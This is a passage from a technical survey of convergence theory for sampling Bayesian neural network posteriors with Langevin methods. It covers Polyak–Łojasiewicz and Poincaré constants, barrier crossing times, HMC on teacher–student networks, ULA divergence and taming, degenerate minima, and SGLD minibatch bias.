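More data can also make the constant smaller. The relevant condition comes from optimisation, where it explains why gradient descent can succeed without convexity. A function F with minimum value F\* satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition with constant C_PL if

F(w) − F\* ≤ (C_PL/2)·|∇F(w)|² for every w

The gradient can then vanish only at a global minimum, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps reduces the excess loss exponentially fast. The log-Sobolev inequality has the same form, with the KL divergence in place of the excess loss and the Fisher information in place of the squared gradient norm.

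Every strongly convex function satisfies the PL condition, and so do some non-convex functions, such as F(x) = x² + 3 sin²x. This function's second derivative is −4 at x = π/2, but its only stationary point is the minimum at 0.

*The ballistic limit of the log-Sobolev constant equals the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant* (Chewi and Stromme, 2024) studies the target exp(−βF) for such functions as β grows. If F has a unique minimiser and satisfies a mild growth condition, β·C_LS tends to C_PL and β·C_P tends to the inverse of the smallest curvature at the minimiser. In the example these limits are about 5.7 and ⅛. The first depends on the whole landscape, including the nearly flat stretch around x = 2.2, while the second depends only on the bottom of the well.

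For a posterior with β = N, the smoothness constant of the potential βF grows in proportion to N, while C_LS shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Vempala and Wibisono's step count depends on these two constants only through the square of their product, so it does not grow with the amount of data.

However, network losses do not have unique minimisers. Even the toy network has two, and many networks have curves or surfaces of minima. In these cases the constant cannot shrink to zero, because at low temperature the target spreads over the set of minimisers and the diffusion has to travel across that set.

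Gong, He and Shen (2025), in *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Measures*, proved that the constant need not grow either. They made three main assumptions about the loss F:

- It satisfies a PL condition near its minima.
- Its only other critical points are strict local maxima, so it has no saddles.
- Its minima lie in a bounded region, and outside that region the gradient grows at least in proportion to the distance from them.

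Under these assumptions, in two or more dimensions, the minima form a single connected set S, because a path between two separate valleys would have to cross a saddle. For large enough β, C_P is then at most a constant divided by λ1(S), which measures how fast a Brownian motion on S spreads over it. λ1(S) does not depend on β.

One example is F(w) = |w|³/3 − |w|²/2, which in the plane has a ring of minima at radius 1 and a local maximum at the centre. As β grows, the target concentrates on the ring and C_P tends to 1. With two separate minima, C_P would grow exponentially. The number of ULA steps still grows with β, because the walls around the ring get steeper, so the step size has to shrink.

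Chen and Sridharan object that, for typical smooth losses, the bound contains a factor exponential in d. Their theorem avoids this factor and covers a larger class of losses. It assumes that gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches a global minimum from every starting point, and it also needs some regularity and growth conditions. For β of at least order d, C_P is then at most of order C_local + 1/β, where C_local is the Poincaré constant of the target restricted to a neighbourhood of the minimisers.

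C_local cannot be left out, even when the minimisers are connected. Suppose they fill a dumbbell, two large balls joined by a thin tube, and the loss is the squared distance to this set. Gradient descent reaches a minimiser from any starting point, but the diffusion rarely enters the tube, so it takes a very long time to get from one ball to the other.

The requirement on β also matters for networks. Chen and Sridharan justify it with statistical models in which the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. An ordinary posterior has β = N, so a network with many more weights than training examples does not meet the requirement. Chen and Sridharan note that the rank of the Hessian can replace d for smooth PL losses, which could make the requirement easier to meet.

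*Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (Fornasier, Sun and Ward, 2025) drops the requirement that the minima lie in a bounded region. It shows that the diffusion first approaches the minimisers exponentially fast, then spreads slowly along them. In the second phase the paper's error measure, the average of |∇(ρ/π)|² under exp(−βF), falls only in proportion to 1/t, and the paper gives no rate for the standard distances. If the minimisers extend to infinity, exp(−βF) usually has an infinite integral, and the diffusion spreads out forever. This happens with the toy network's loss alone. Its valleys narrow as they run outwards, but too slowly to make the integral finite, so the posterior is a probability distribution only because of the prior.

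### The toy network at the origin

A single formula decides where the PL condition holds for the toy network. For data with best-fitting slope c, take the loss F = (w1·w2 − c)². Its gradient satisfies

|∇F|² = 4|w|² · F

The PL condition needs |∇F|²/F to stay above a positive number, so it can fail only near the origin.

When c = 1, every point on the valley floor has |w|² ≥ 2, so the ratio is at least 8 there and the PL condition holds locally around each valley. The condition fails globally because the origin is a saddle with F = 1 and zero gradient. That saddle also violates the assumptions of Gong and colleagues. *Rapid mixing for Gibbs measures in Riemannian manifolds* (2026), which proves low-temperature log-Sobolev inequalities on curved spaces, identifies rapid escape from saddle points as the major obstacle.

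When c = 0, the input has no effect on the output in the data, and the loss is F = (w1·w2)². Its minimisers are the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin and so form one connected set. There are no saddles or separate valleys, but the PL condition still fails, this time at a global minimum. The ratio |∇F|²/F is 0.0008 at (0.01, 0.01) and tends to zero towards the origin, so no positive constant works in any neighbourhood of the origin.

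In a larger network, the gradient with respect to other weights may keep the ratio away from zero at such a point. Chewi and Stromme cite a proof that sufficiently wide networks satisfy the PL condition near their initialisation, but a posterior with a Gaussian prior is not confined to that neighbourhood.

The loss (w1·w2)² does satisfy a weaker condition. Since |w|² ≥ 2|w1·w2| = 2√F, the gradient obeys

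|∇F|² ≥ 8·F^(3/2)

This is a Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, which allows the gradient to shrink faster near the minimum than the PL condition does. Chen and Sridharan's theorem also holds with this condition in place of the PL condition. C_local is then the Poincaré constant of the target near the two crossing axes. It depends on how easily the diffusion moves from one axis to the other at the origin and, because the axes are infinitely long, on how strongly the prior confines the weights.

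## Barriers between regions of the posterior

The toy network's Poincaré constant grows like exp(A/2) because the diffusion rarely crosses the saddle between the two valleys. This saddle is an energy barrier, meaning that the potential rises between two regions of high probability. A posterior can also have an entropic barrier, where the potential falls all the way to the region that holds the mass, but that region is so small compared with its surroundings that the noise keeps carrying the sampler away from it.

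### Crossing times in the toy network

At the two minima the product w1·w2 equals 1 − 1/A. The loss term there contributes (A/2)·(1/A²) = 1/(2A) and the prior term contributes 1 − 1/A, so V = 1 − 1/(2A). At the origin V = A/2. The barrier is the difference:

A/2 − 1 + 1/(2A)

The Eyring–Kramers formula turns a barrier into a waiting time. It grew out of work on the speed of chemical reactions by the chemist Henry Eyring and the physicist Hendrik Kramers in the 1930s and 1940. If the Langevin diffusion starts at a minimum m and must cross a saddle s to reach another minimum, the formula gives the mean time as

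T ≈ (2π/|λ|) · √(|det ∇²V(s)| / det ∇²V(m)) · exp(V(s) − V(m))

where λ is the negative eigenvalue of the Hessian at the saddle. The exponential reflects how rarely the diffusion gets as high as the saddle. The square root compares widths: the wait is longer if the pass is narrow or the valley is roomy. The first factor is small when the potential drops steeply on the far side of the saddle.

For the toy network, the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 1 − A and 1 + A, and the Hessian at either minimum has eigenvalues 2 and 2A − 2. Substituting these gives

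T ≈ π · √(A + 1)/(A − 1) · exp(A/2 − 1 + 1/(2A))

| A | Barrier | Mean time to change valleys |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.05 | 66 |
| 20 | 9.03 | 6,300 |
| 40 | 19.01 | 9 × 10⁷ |
| 100 | 49.01 | 6 × 10²⁰ |

At A = 20, ULA with a step size of 0.001 takes roughly six million steps to move from one valley to the other, which is a crossing time of about 6,000. The Poincaré constant of two equal valleys is about half the crossing time, so at A = 20 it is about 3,000. Doubling the data to A = 40 multiplies the crossing time by about 15,000.

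The formula becomes exact only as the barrier grows, and it treats the bottom of the valley as a quadratic bowl, although the toy network's valley bends. Integrating exp(−V) over the whole valley instead lowers the estimates for A = 20 and A = 40 by 7 to 8%. This error is small because the crossing time depends on the valley's total mass and very little on its shape.

Momentum does not remove the barrier. An exact HMC trajectory conserves its total energy H, so it can pass between the valleys only if H is at least A/2. If the valley were Gaussian, H would exceed its minimum by more than b with probability (1 + b)·exp(−b). Setting b to the barrier heights in the table, about 0.12% of trajectories have enough energy to cross at A = 20, and about one in nine million at A = 40. HMC crosses more often than ULA for the same computation, but its waiting time also grows exponentially with the amount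 of data.

### Copies of the same network

The toy network's two valleys are copies of each other, and larger networks have many more such copies. A hidden unit with the tanh activation adds v·tanh(w·x) to the output. Since tanh is an odd function, reversing the signs of v and w together changes nothing, and neither does listing the hidden units in a different order. A layer of k tanh units therefore has

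2^k · k!

equivalent settings of its weights. There are 8 at width 2, about 3.7 billion at width 10 and about 10¹⁸⁸ at width 100. The usual Gaussian prior gives all of them the same density, so the posterior contains an exact copy of each region for every combination of signs and orderings. In a deeper network the counts for the separate layers multiply. Units with the ReLU activation, max(0, z), have no sign symmetry, but their order is still arbitrary.

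The logarithm of 2^k · k!, the number of signed reorderings of k hidden units, grows only like k·log k, whereas a layer with d inputs has k·d weights. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, therefore treat signed reorderings as negligible when they calculate how much the data reveal about each weight. A sampler that samples only one copy also gets the averaged predictions right, as in the toy network.

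Other regions of low loss are not copies of each other. Researchers often study them in a teacher–student setup, where a fixed "teacher" network with random weights labels the data and a "student" network with the same architecture learns from those labels. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) trained ReLU students with output weights fixed at 1. As student units begin to match teacher units, the gradient pushes a student unit just as strongly towards the reverse of a teacher unit as towards the unit itself. Only matching the unit itself reproduces the teacher, so students end up in worse solutions with some units reversed. Zhou and colleagues note that Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir had reported such solutions for ReLU networks, and that adding a few extra units can overcome the problem.

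### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Whether such regions are isolated depends on the width of the network. Give the toy network a second hidden unit, so that f(x) = (a1·b1 + a2·b2)x, and keep the same data and prior. The potential is

V = (A/2)(a1·b1 + a2·b2 − 1)² + (a1² + a2² + b1² + b2²)/2

If a1 = b1 = r·cos θ and a2 = b2 = r·sin θ, with r² = 1 − 1/A, then a1·b1 + a2·b2 = r² for every θ, so V stays at its minimum. At θ = 0 only the first unit has nonzero weights, at θ = π/2 only the second does, and at θ = π only the first does again, with both signs reversed. All these copies lie on one circle, and the diffusion can move around it in a few time units without having to climb to higher V. At A = 20, the one-unit network needs 6,300 time units to get from one copy to the other.

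The circle exists because the network is linear and its units can be rotated into each other. Nonlinear networks lack this continuous symmetry, but their solutions can still be connected. In 2021, Berfin Şimşek and colleagues proved that if the smallest network that fits the data perfectly has separate copies of its solution, adding one unit to each layer joins them all into a single connected set of zero loss.

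Experiments had already cast doubt on the idea that modes are isolated. In 2018 Timur Garipov and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random starts. They found that the loss was high on the straight line between two trained networks, but that the training loss stayed nearly constant along simple curves joining them. Felix Draxler and colleagues found similar paths the same year, using a method that chemists use to find the lowest-energy path between two arrangements of a molecule. In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the barrier on the straight line comes mostly from the arbitrary order of the units. Samuel Ainsworth, Jonathan Hayase and Siddhartha Srinivasa supported this in 2022 by reordering the units of one image classifier to match another. For sufficiently wide networks, the straight line then had no barrier in the loss.

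These paths don't show that a sampler can travel between the networks. Papers usually plot the mean loss per example, while V contains the sum. With 50,000 training images, a rise of 0.001 in the mean loss raises V by 50, which at inverse temperature 1 lowers the posterior density by a factor of exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. A path that looks flat on a plot can therefore have a barrier that a sampler would almost never cross. Researchers also find the paths by optimising a curve between two known endpoints, whereas a sampler has to find one by chance. How often it does so depends on how wide the path is in the other directions.

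### Barriers made of volume

The width of a region alone can keep a sampler from leaving it, even when the potential has a single minimum and slopes towards it everywhere. *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors* (Bandeira, Maillard and colleagues, 2022) explains the effect with an unknown direction θ0 on the unit sphere in n dimensions and a uniform prior over the sphere. The log-likelihood in the paper's simplified model is n·λ·m³/2, where m is the cosine of the angle between θ and θ0 and λ is the signal strength. It increases all the way to θ0.

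The sphere has much less room near θ0 than at the equator, where m = 0. The volume of the band of points with cosine m is proportional to about (1 − m²)^(n/2). Multiplying volume by likelihood gives the band a posterior mass of about exp(n·F(m)), with

F(m) = λm³/2 + ½·log(1 − m²)

For small m, the loss of volume, −m²/2, outweighs the gain in likelihood, which is of order m³. For larger m, the gain outweighs the loss. Bandeira and colleagues plot F for λ = 2.1, where it falls from 0 at the equator to −0.020 at m = 0.37 and then rises to 0.030 at m = 0.76.

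With n = 1,000, the band where the cosine with θ0 is around 0.76 has about 10¹³ times as much mass as the equator, so it holds practically the whole posterior. The band at 0.37 has about a billionth of the equator's mass. A random starting point lies near the equator, with a cosine of about 0.03. The gradient there points towards θ0, but it is weak, and noise in nearly every direction pushes the sampler back to the equator.

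A short argument turns these masses into a waiting time. Take any Markov chain that has the posterior Π as its stationary distribution, and start it from a draw of the posterior restricted to a region S. The starting density is at most 1/Π(S) times the posterior density, and every step preserves this bound. At any given step, the chain is therefore in another region W with probability at most Π(W)/Π(S), and so

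P(the chain visits W within K steps) ≤ K · Π(W)/Π(S)

If S is the equatorial region and W the band at 0.37, the chain needs several hundred million steps for a 50% chance of visiting W. If its steps are too short to jump over W, it needs at least that many for the same chance of reaching the region beyond.

The main theorems concern regression, where N noisy observations depend on D unknown parameters and D grows in proportion to N. One of the priors is Gaussian with variance 1/D for each parameter, so nearly all its mass lies at a distance of about 1 from the origin. The true parameter vector is the origin. Bandeira and colleagues construct a regression function whose expected log-likelihood depends only on the distance from the origin. This log-likelihood has a single peak, is concave near the peak, and decreases with distance, steeply at first and then gently.

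Gentle slopes lose to volume in high dimension. Moving a thin shell from radius 2/3 to radius 1/3 divides its prior mass by about exp(0.53·D). If the outer slope is ρ, the log-likelihood gains only ρN/6 over the same distance. Closer to the truth, the steep part of the likelihood more than makes up for the lost volume, and a small ball around the origin ends up with almost all the posterior mass. Bandeira and colleagues prove that a chain started at radius 2/3 can nevertheless need a number of steps exponential in N to enter that ball. The theorem has three conditions:

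- The chain must have the exact posterior as its stationary distribution. MALA meets this condition. ULA and SGLD do not, because their limits are biased.
- The steps must be local, which means that long jumps have exponentially small probability. MALA meets this condition if its step size is at most a constant divided by N. The gradient's Lipschitz constant is of order D here, so a useful step size would have to be about that small anyway.
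- The start must be bad. The theorem guarantees that at least one bad starting point exists in the shell, and the proof also covers starts drawn at random from a continuous distribution on it.

The third condition is less restrictive than the word "worst-case" suggests. In the version for MALA, the bad shell has radius 1, which is where draws from the prior usually land. Still, the theorem does not show that every start fails. For the original problem on the sphere, where the data contain noise, earlier work had found special points near the equator from which the Langevin diffusion finds useful information about θ0. Bandeira and colleagues leave the question of more general starts open for that problem.

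The theorem uses an artificial regression function, not a neural network, so it does not show that network posteriors behave this way. It does rule out any general proof that a single peak is enough. It also explains why earlier polynomial-time results for nonlinear regression, which rely on log-concavity near the truth, assume that the sampler starts inside the well-behaved region. Bandeira and colleagues conclude that this assumption is essential in principle for problems with as many parameters as observations. Their examples don't cover non-local methods, and they mention parallel tempering as a possible way around the barrier. This method runs copies of the chain at several temperatures and swaps their states.

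### HMC on teacher–student networks

For networks the evidence is experimental. Barbier and colleagues sampled the posterior of a student with d inputs and one hidden layer of k = d/2 units,

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ v_i · σ(w_i·x/√d)

where σ is the activation function. The inputs are Gaussian, the teacher's hidden weights are Gaussian, and the labels contain a little Gaussian noise. The student uses the correct prior and noise level, and its output weights v_i equal the teacher's, so the sampler has to find only the k·d hidden weights. The number of examples is α·d², comparable with the number of weights.

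In this setting, theory from the physics of disordered materials predicts two kinds of solution. In the "universal" solution, the student reproduces a quadratic approximation of the teacher, but none of its units resembles a teacher unit. In the "specialised" solution, individual student units line up with individual teacher units, and the prediction error is lower. Once α passes a threshold, the specialised solution holds nearly all the posterior mass. The predicted error curves match HMC runs started at the teacher's weights, though the derivation is not a proof.

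In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) ran HMC on a ReLU network with 150 inputs, 75 hidden units, 11,250 hidden weights and equal output weights. HMC reached the specialised solution only when it started near the teacher, not when it started from a random point.

*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* measures how the difficulty grows with size. The activation is a cubic polynomial and α = 1, so there are twice as many examples as hidden weights. The specialisation thresholds are much lower, at 0.26 when all output weights are equal, 0.30 when they are random signs and 0.02 when they are Gaussian. Barbier and colleagues ran up to 4,000 HMC iterations, each with 10 leapfrog steps, at several values of d, and counted the iterations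 until the student did better than the universal solution allows. They then fitted an exponential exp(a·d + b) and a power law a·d^b to the counts and compared the fits with a χ² test, in which a smaller value means a better fit.

| Output weights | χ² of the exponential | χ² of the power law |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1.1–2.2 | 6.4–8.0 |
| Random signs | 1.7–2.1 | 7.7–8.6 |
| Gaussian | 0.3–0.7 | 0.4–0.6 |

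The ranges cover three definitions of success. The exponential fits clearly better for equal or random-sign output weights, but for Gaussian output weights the test cannot tell which fit is better. The fitted exponential is in d, and the number of hidden weights is d²/2, so the time grows exponentially in the square root of that number. Because the fit covers a limited range of sizes, it is evidence about the trend but doesn't prove that it continues.

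The output weights set how strongly each teacher unit affects the labels. With Gaussian output weights, the units with the largest weights specialise first, whereas with equal weights nearly all units have to specialise together, which makes the transition abrupt.

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) tracks the prediction error during HMC runs. With ReLU or tanh activations and output weights that take only a few values, HMC from a random start quickly reaches the error of the universal solution. At large d, the error then plateaus for a time that grows exponentially with d. Training with the Adam optimiser shows similar plateaus.

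A user could easily mistake the plateau for convergence. In theory, once the chain has reached equilibrium, certain identities hold between averages over posterior samples and quantities that involve the true weights. Barbier and colleagues found that samples from the plateau satisfy these identities too. The universal solution is therefore metastable, meaning that on the time scale of the run, the chain behaves as if it had reached its target. The better region shows up only in a run that starts at the teacher's weights, which nobody has for a real dataset.

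With equal output weights, the posterior contains a specialised region for each of the k! orderings of the units, and the sampler needs to find only one. These symmetric copies don't help it, because the universal solution still takes up more volume. Zhou and colleagues explain that, in this case, the quadratic part of the teacher fixes the student's weight matrix only up to a rotation that mixes the hidden units. With 100 units, these rotations form a 4,950-dimensional space. The specialised solutions lie close to the few rotations that merely reorder the units, so this barrier looks at least partly entropic.

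Gradient training on a stream of new data has much milder scaling. Zhou and colleagues derived the time that stochastic gradient descent needs for specialisation when k and d grow together. The result depends on r, the lowest degree above two in the expansion of the activation function in Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs. It is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. The number of training steps is of order

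k^r / (log k)^(r−2)

This is polynomial in network size. At a fixed learning rate, the same theory gives a lower power, k^(1+r/2) up to logarithms. The measured times followed that prediction in simulations with up to 560 inputs and 560 hidden units.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Zhou and colleagues train the student to reduce its error on noiseless labels, while HMC has to sample a posterior. Most importantly, their training uses a fresh example at every step, so with r = 3 the student trains on about k³/log k examples. The posterior experiments fix the dataset at α·d² examples, which a sampler has to reuse. Other researchers have shown that in narrower networks, reusing examples lets gradient training learn features it would otherwise find very slowly. Zhou and colleagues list the effect of reuse on specialisation in wide networks as an open problem.

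## Steep gradients, degenerate minima and minibatch noise

Even when a sampler stays inside one valley and has no energy barrier to cross, the step counts proved for single-peaked targets don't apply. They assume that the curvature of V stays below some constant L, and many local arguments also assume that V is roughly quadratic near its minimum. Theorems about minibatches also assume limits on the gradient noise. Network posteriors violate each of these assumptions, which sometimes invalidates only the proof and sometimes makes the sampler return wrong answers.

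### Gradients that grow too fast

Hitchcock and Hoogland show that, with probability one over the random data, the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N. Its curvature can therefore grow like the distance from the origin to the power 2N − 2. The curvature is constant for one layer, but with two or more layers it is unbounded and the gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant L.

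Classification losses have gradients that grow more slowly, but their curvature can also be unbounded. For one example with output w1·w2, the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−w1·w2)) has a gradient of norm at most |w|, so it grows at most linearly. The loss's curvature in the w2 direction at (w1, 0) is w1²/4, which has no upper limit.

On the toy network, steep gradients can make ULA diverge. On the diagonal w1 = w2 = s, a step without noise gives

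s ← s · (1 − h(A(s² − 1) + 1))

The point lands further from the origin than it started if s² > 1 + (2/h − 1)/A. At A = 20 and h = 0.01, this happens beyond s ≈ 3.3. A chain started at 3.4 goes to −3.8, then to 6.6, −49, 23,000 and −2.5 × 10¹², and overflows 32-bit arithmetic within two more steps. The injected noise, about 0.14 per weight at each step, is far too small to stop this.

Roberts and Tweedie (1996), in *Exponential convergence of Langevin distributions and their discrete approximations*, showed that the diffusion can converge exponentially fast while its simple discretisations do not converge. In one dimension, the diffusion converges exponentially for tails like exp(−γ|x|^b) if and only if b ≥ 1, so a target like exp(−x⁴) causes it no trouble. Mattingly, Stuart and Higham, in *Ergodicity For SDEs and Approximations*, worked out what ULA does on such a target, using the process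 dX = −X³ dt + dB. They proved two things:

- If the average of X² at the start is at least 2/h, it grows to infinity.
- From any starting point, and at any step size, there is a positive probability that |X| is at least 2ⁿ/√h after every step n.

The second proof needs only one very large random increment, which moves the chain to |X| ≥ 2/√h. From there, each step multiplies |X| by at least 3 before noise is added. The later increments then only have to stay below a limit that doubles at every step, which they do with positive probability.

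Strictly speaking, then, ULA has no stationary distribution on this target. The chain eventually escapes, and the distribution a user sees before that is metastable. But at h = 0.01 the steps become unstable only beyond |X| ≈ 14, where the target density is exp(−20,000) times its peak value. A chain that starts near the centre will not reach that region in any run a computer could finish.

Hutzenthaler and Jentzen (2009) proved in *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method* that, for a large class of processes whose coefficients grow faster than linearly, the mean squared difference between the exact process and the simulated one goes to infinity as the step size shrinks, even over a fixed time. The divergence comes from paths too rare to see in practice, while the typical simulated path stays close to the exact one. A smaller step makes an escape less likely, but it also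 leaves more steps in which an escaped chain can cube its size, and the growth in size outweighs the fall in probability.

ULA has more trouble with the toy network than with the one-dimensional example, because the sides of the valley get steeper along its length. On the floor, the curvature across the valley is A|w|² + 1. Once this exceeds 2/h, ULA's gradient step overshoots the floor and ends farther from it than it started. At A = 20 and h = 0.01 the limit is |w|² ≈ 10, and about 0.3% of the posterior lies beyond it. The sampler therefore misrepresents a part of the valley that it should visit regularly, even if it never diverges. With h = 0.001 the limit is |w|² ≈ 100, and the posterior mass beyond it is about 10⁻²³.

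Steep gradients can thus make the algorithm itself fail when the step is too large or the chain starts far out. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's deep linear networks, many SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes that gave the most accurate estimates. With a small enough step and a start at trained weights, steep gradients are mostly an obstacle to proving convergence.

### Tamed steps

An accept/reject step prevents the blow-up, but a chain that starts in the unstable region still gets stuck there. At s = 3.4 in the example above, MALA rejects almost every proposal. Mattingly and colleagues recommend implicit steps, which use the gradient at the new point instead of the old one. These are stable, but each step requires solving a nonlinear system of equations in all the weights.

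Taming is cheaper. The simplest version replaces the gradient ∇V by

∇V / (1 + h|∇V|)

so that the gradient part of a step is never longer than 1. At (3.4, 3.4) ULA would move the weights by 10.2, whereas the tamed step moves them by 0.91, to about (2.76, 2.76). The price is a bias in the region that matters. At (1.1, 1.1) taming weakens the gradient by about 8%.

Lytras and Mertikopoulos, in *Tamed Langevin Sampling Under Weaker Conditions*, prove step counts for a version that leaves a linearly growing part of the gradient alone and tames the rest. They allow the curvature to grow like any power of the distance from the origin, and they require the gradient to point back towards the origin far out. They also need one of the isoperimetric inequalities:

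| Assumption on the target | Steps for a KL divergence of ε | Steps for a total variation of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Log-Sobolev inequality | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| Poincaré inequality, and curvature bounded below | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁶ |

These counts leave out logarithms and constants. The constants are polynomial in the dimension d, which improves on some earlier tamed schemes whose constants were exponential in d. But by the formula in the log-Sobolev theorem, the polynomial's leading power is up to d¹² for a two-layer linear network and d³⁰ for a three-layer one.

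The toy network violates the assumption in the table's second row, because its curvature across the diagonal, A(1 − w1·w2) + 1, goes to minus infinity as w1·w2 grows. Lytras and Mertikopoulos also have a regularised scheme that needs only the Poincaré inequality and does cover the toy network. Taming fixes the discretisation but does not lower the barriers, so the scheme's bound still depends on the Poincaré constant, which grows like exp(A/2).

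With activation functions that have kinks, such as ReLU, V has no second derivative at some points. *The Performance Of The Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm Without Smoothness Assumptions* (Johnston, Lytras et al., 2025) proves bounds for ULA on such potentials if the gradient grows at most linearly and V is strongly convex far from the origin. The bounds also require that adding a multiple of |w|² makes V convex, which allows the slope to jump up at a kink but not down. Even a single ReLU unit fitted to the label 1 violates this condition, because the slope of its loss, (max(0, w) − 1)², drops from 0 to −2 at w = 0.

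### Degenerate minima

A minimum is degenerate if the Hessian of the loss has a zero eigenvalue there. Networks have such minima for many reasons, and Hitchcock and Hoogland list about a dozen. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the function. If a ReLU unit never activates on the data, its outgoing weights can take any value. If two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.

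Degenerate minima and steep gradients occur together in deep linear networks, but neither implies the other. The function x⁴/(1 + x²) has a degenerate minimum and bounded curvature, while (x² − 1)² has steep gradients and no degenerate minimum.

The trouble with degenerate minima is that they don't have the volume of a Gaussian peak. Around an ordinary minimum, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid. Its volume is proportional to

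ε^(d/2) / √(det H)

where H is the Hessian. At a degenerate minimum det H is zero and the formula gives infinity. The correct law, for small ε, is

c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient, m is a whole number called its multiplicity, and c is a constant.

The loss F = (w1·w2)², which is the toy network's loss when the best-fitting slope is 0, shows both parts of this law. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with F ≤ ε is exactly

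4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

so λ = ½ and m = 2. For ε = 10⁻⁴ the area is 0.22, about 700 times that of the round bowl w1² + w2² ≤ ε. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the bowl by 100 and this region by only 7.

A Gaussian approximation of the posterior at the origin is very inaccurate here. The Hessian of the loss is zero there, so only the prior contributes curvature, and the approximation is a standard Gaussian regardless of the amount of data. At A = 1000, the standard deviation of w1·w2 is 1 under the approximation but about 0.028 under the true posterior. The approximation also overestimates the normalising constant by a factor of 9 at A = 1000 and about 160 at A = 10⁶.

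The posterior mass near a minimum shrinks roughly like N^(−λ) with the number of examples N, so among regions of equal loss, those with smaller λ hold a growing share of the mass as data accumulate. A region whose λ is smaller by 10 gains a factor of about 10⁴⁰ over the other at N = 10,000. In deep linear networks, λ is always half the codimension of the set of minima, where the codimension is the number of directions in which the set does not extend. In general, λ can be smaller than this. For example, the loss w⁴ has a single minimum on the line, so half the codimension is ½, but λ is ¼.

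Degeneracy slows ULA by a power of the data size but does not by itself make it fail. Consider the target exp(−β(x² + y⁴)). The x direction limits the step size to about 1/β, and the chain needs time of about 1/√β to become nearly independent of its starting point in y, so it takes about √β steps. If the loss does not depend on y and only the prior confines it, the count rises to about β. Hitchcock and Hoogland did find that sampling-based estimates of λ scatter more at the most degenerate points. The Gaussian approximation does fail outright, as does any proof that relies on strong convexity near the minimum.

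### What SGLD samples at a constant step size

Welling and Teh's argument for SGLD lets the step size go to zero, but most users keep it fixed. The consequences are easy to calculate on a one-dimensional Gaussian target with curvature a. If the minibatch adds an error of variance G to each gradient, the variance of the samples settles at

(1/a) · (1 + hG/2) / (1 − ha/2)

The denominator is ULA's bias from before, and the numerator is new. For a correctly specified model, the variance of one example's gradient at the best weights equals its average curvature. This gives G ≈ aN/n for a minibatch of n examples out of N, so the relative excess is about

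h·a·N/(2n)

With N = 50,000, n = 100 and h·a = 0.1, the excess is 25, so the sampled variance is more than 25 times the true variance. Reducing the excess to 1% requires h·a = 0.00004. The chain then needs about 25,000 steps, or 50 passes through the data, for the effect of its starting point to fade.

Nicolas Brosse, Alain Durmus and Éric Moulines showed in 2018 that when the step size is of order 1/N, a natural choice because the curvature grows with N, SGLD's stationary distribution moves away from the posterior as N grows. It comes to resemble that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, because the minibatch error becomes much larger than the injected noise.

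In *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a Bayesian linear regression with 1,000 examples and 20 weights, where the exact posterior is known. They ran 2,000 chains for 10,000 steps and computed the KL divergence between the true posterior and a Gaussian fitted to the samples. Their Monte Carlo reference value is 0.055.

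| Minibatch size | KL, initial step 0.001 | KL, initial step 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19.9 | 0.48 |
| 32 | 2.4 | 0.087 |
| 128 | 0.32 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 (all the data) | 0.058 | 0.052 |

The step size decays during these runs, so the errors come from chains that were already approaching the regime in which SGLD is correct. Mensch and colleagues propose a sampler that moves every weight by ±√(2h) and uses the gradient only to influence the sign, so minibatch error cannot increase the size of any weight's step. It needs about half the minibatch size for comparable accuracy.

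In the toy network, each example's loss depends on the weights only through w1·w2, so minibatch noise pushes the weights across the valley, not along its floor. At A = 20, h = 0.01 and a minibatch of a tenth of the data, this makes the variance across the valley between three and four times too large. The gradient step also has a second-order effect along the floor. If g is the minibatch estimate of the loss's derivative with respect to w1·w2, the gradient step on the loss multiplies w1² − w2² by 1 − h²g². This draws the chain towards the middle of the valley, where the weights are equal in size. In the same example the pull is about as strong as the prior's, so SGLD's samples spread too far across the valley and not far enough along it.

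This bias is a real failure of the algorithm, but recent theorems show that it shrinks in proportion to h under suitable assumptions. Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove this for long-run averages under a family of SGLD schemes that includes the plain constant-step version. They don't give the constant of proportionality explicitly, so the theorem can't be used to work out how small h must be. They also assume a finite L and a noise variance that grows at most like |w|², but on the toy network the variance of the minibatch error can grow like |w|⁶.

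### Samplers with adaptive step sizes

Optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp give each weight its own step size, which is large where that weight's recent gradients have been small. Several samplers use the same idea, the best known being preconditioned SGLD (pSGLD). It multiplies the gradient part of each weight's step by a factor G and the noise part by √G. G is roughly 1 over the square root of a moving average of the squared gradient.

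Letting the step size depend on position changes what the sampler converges to. If the steps are twice as large in some region, the chain crosses it in fewer steps and leaves fewer samples there. In one dimension, the small-step limit is the process

dX = −G·V′ dt + √(2G) dB

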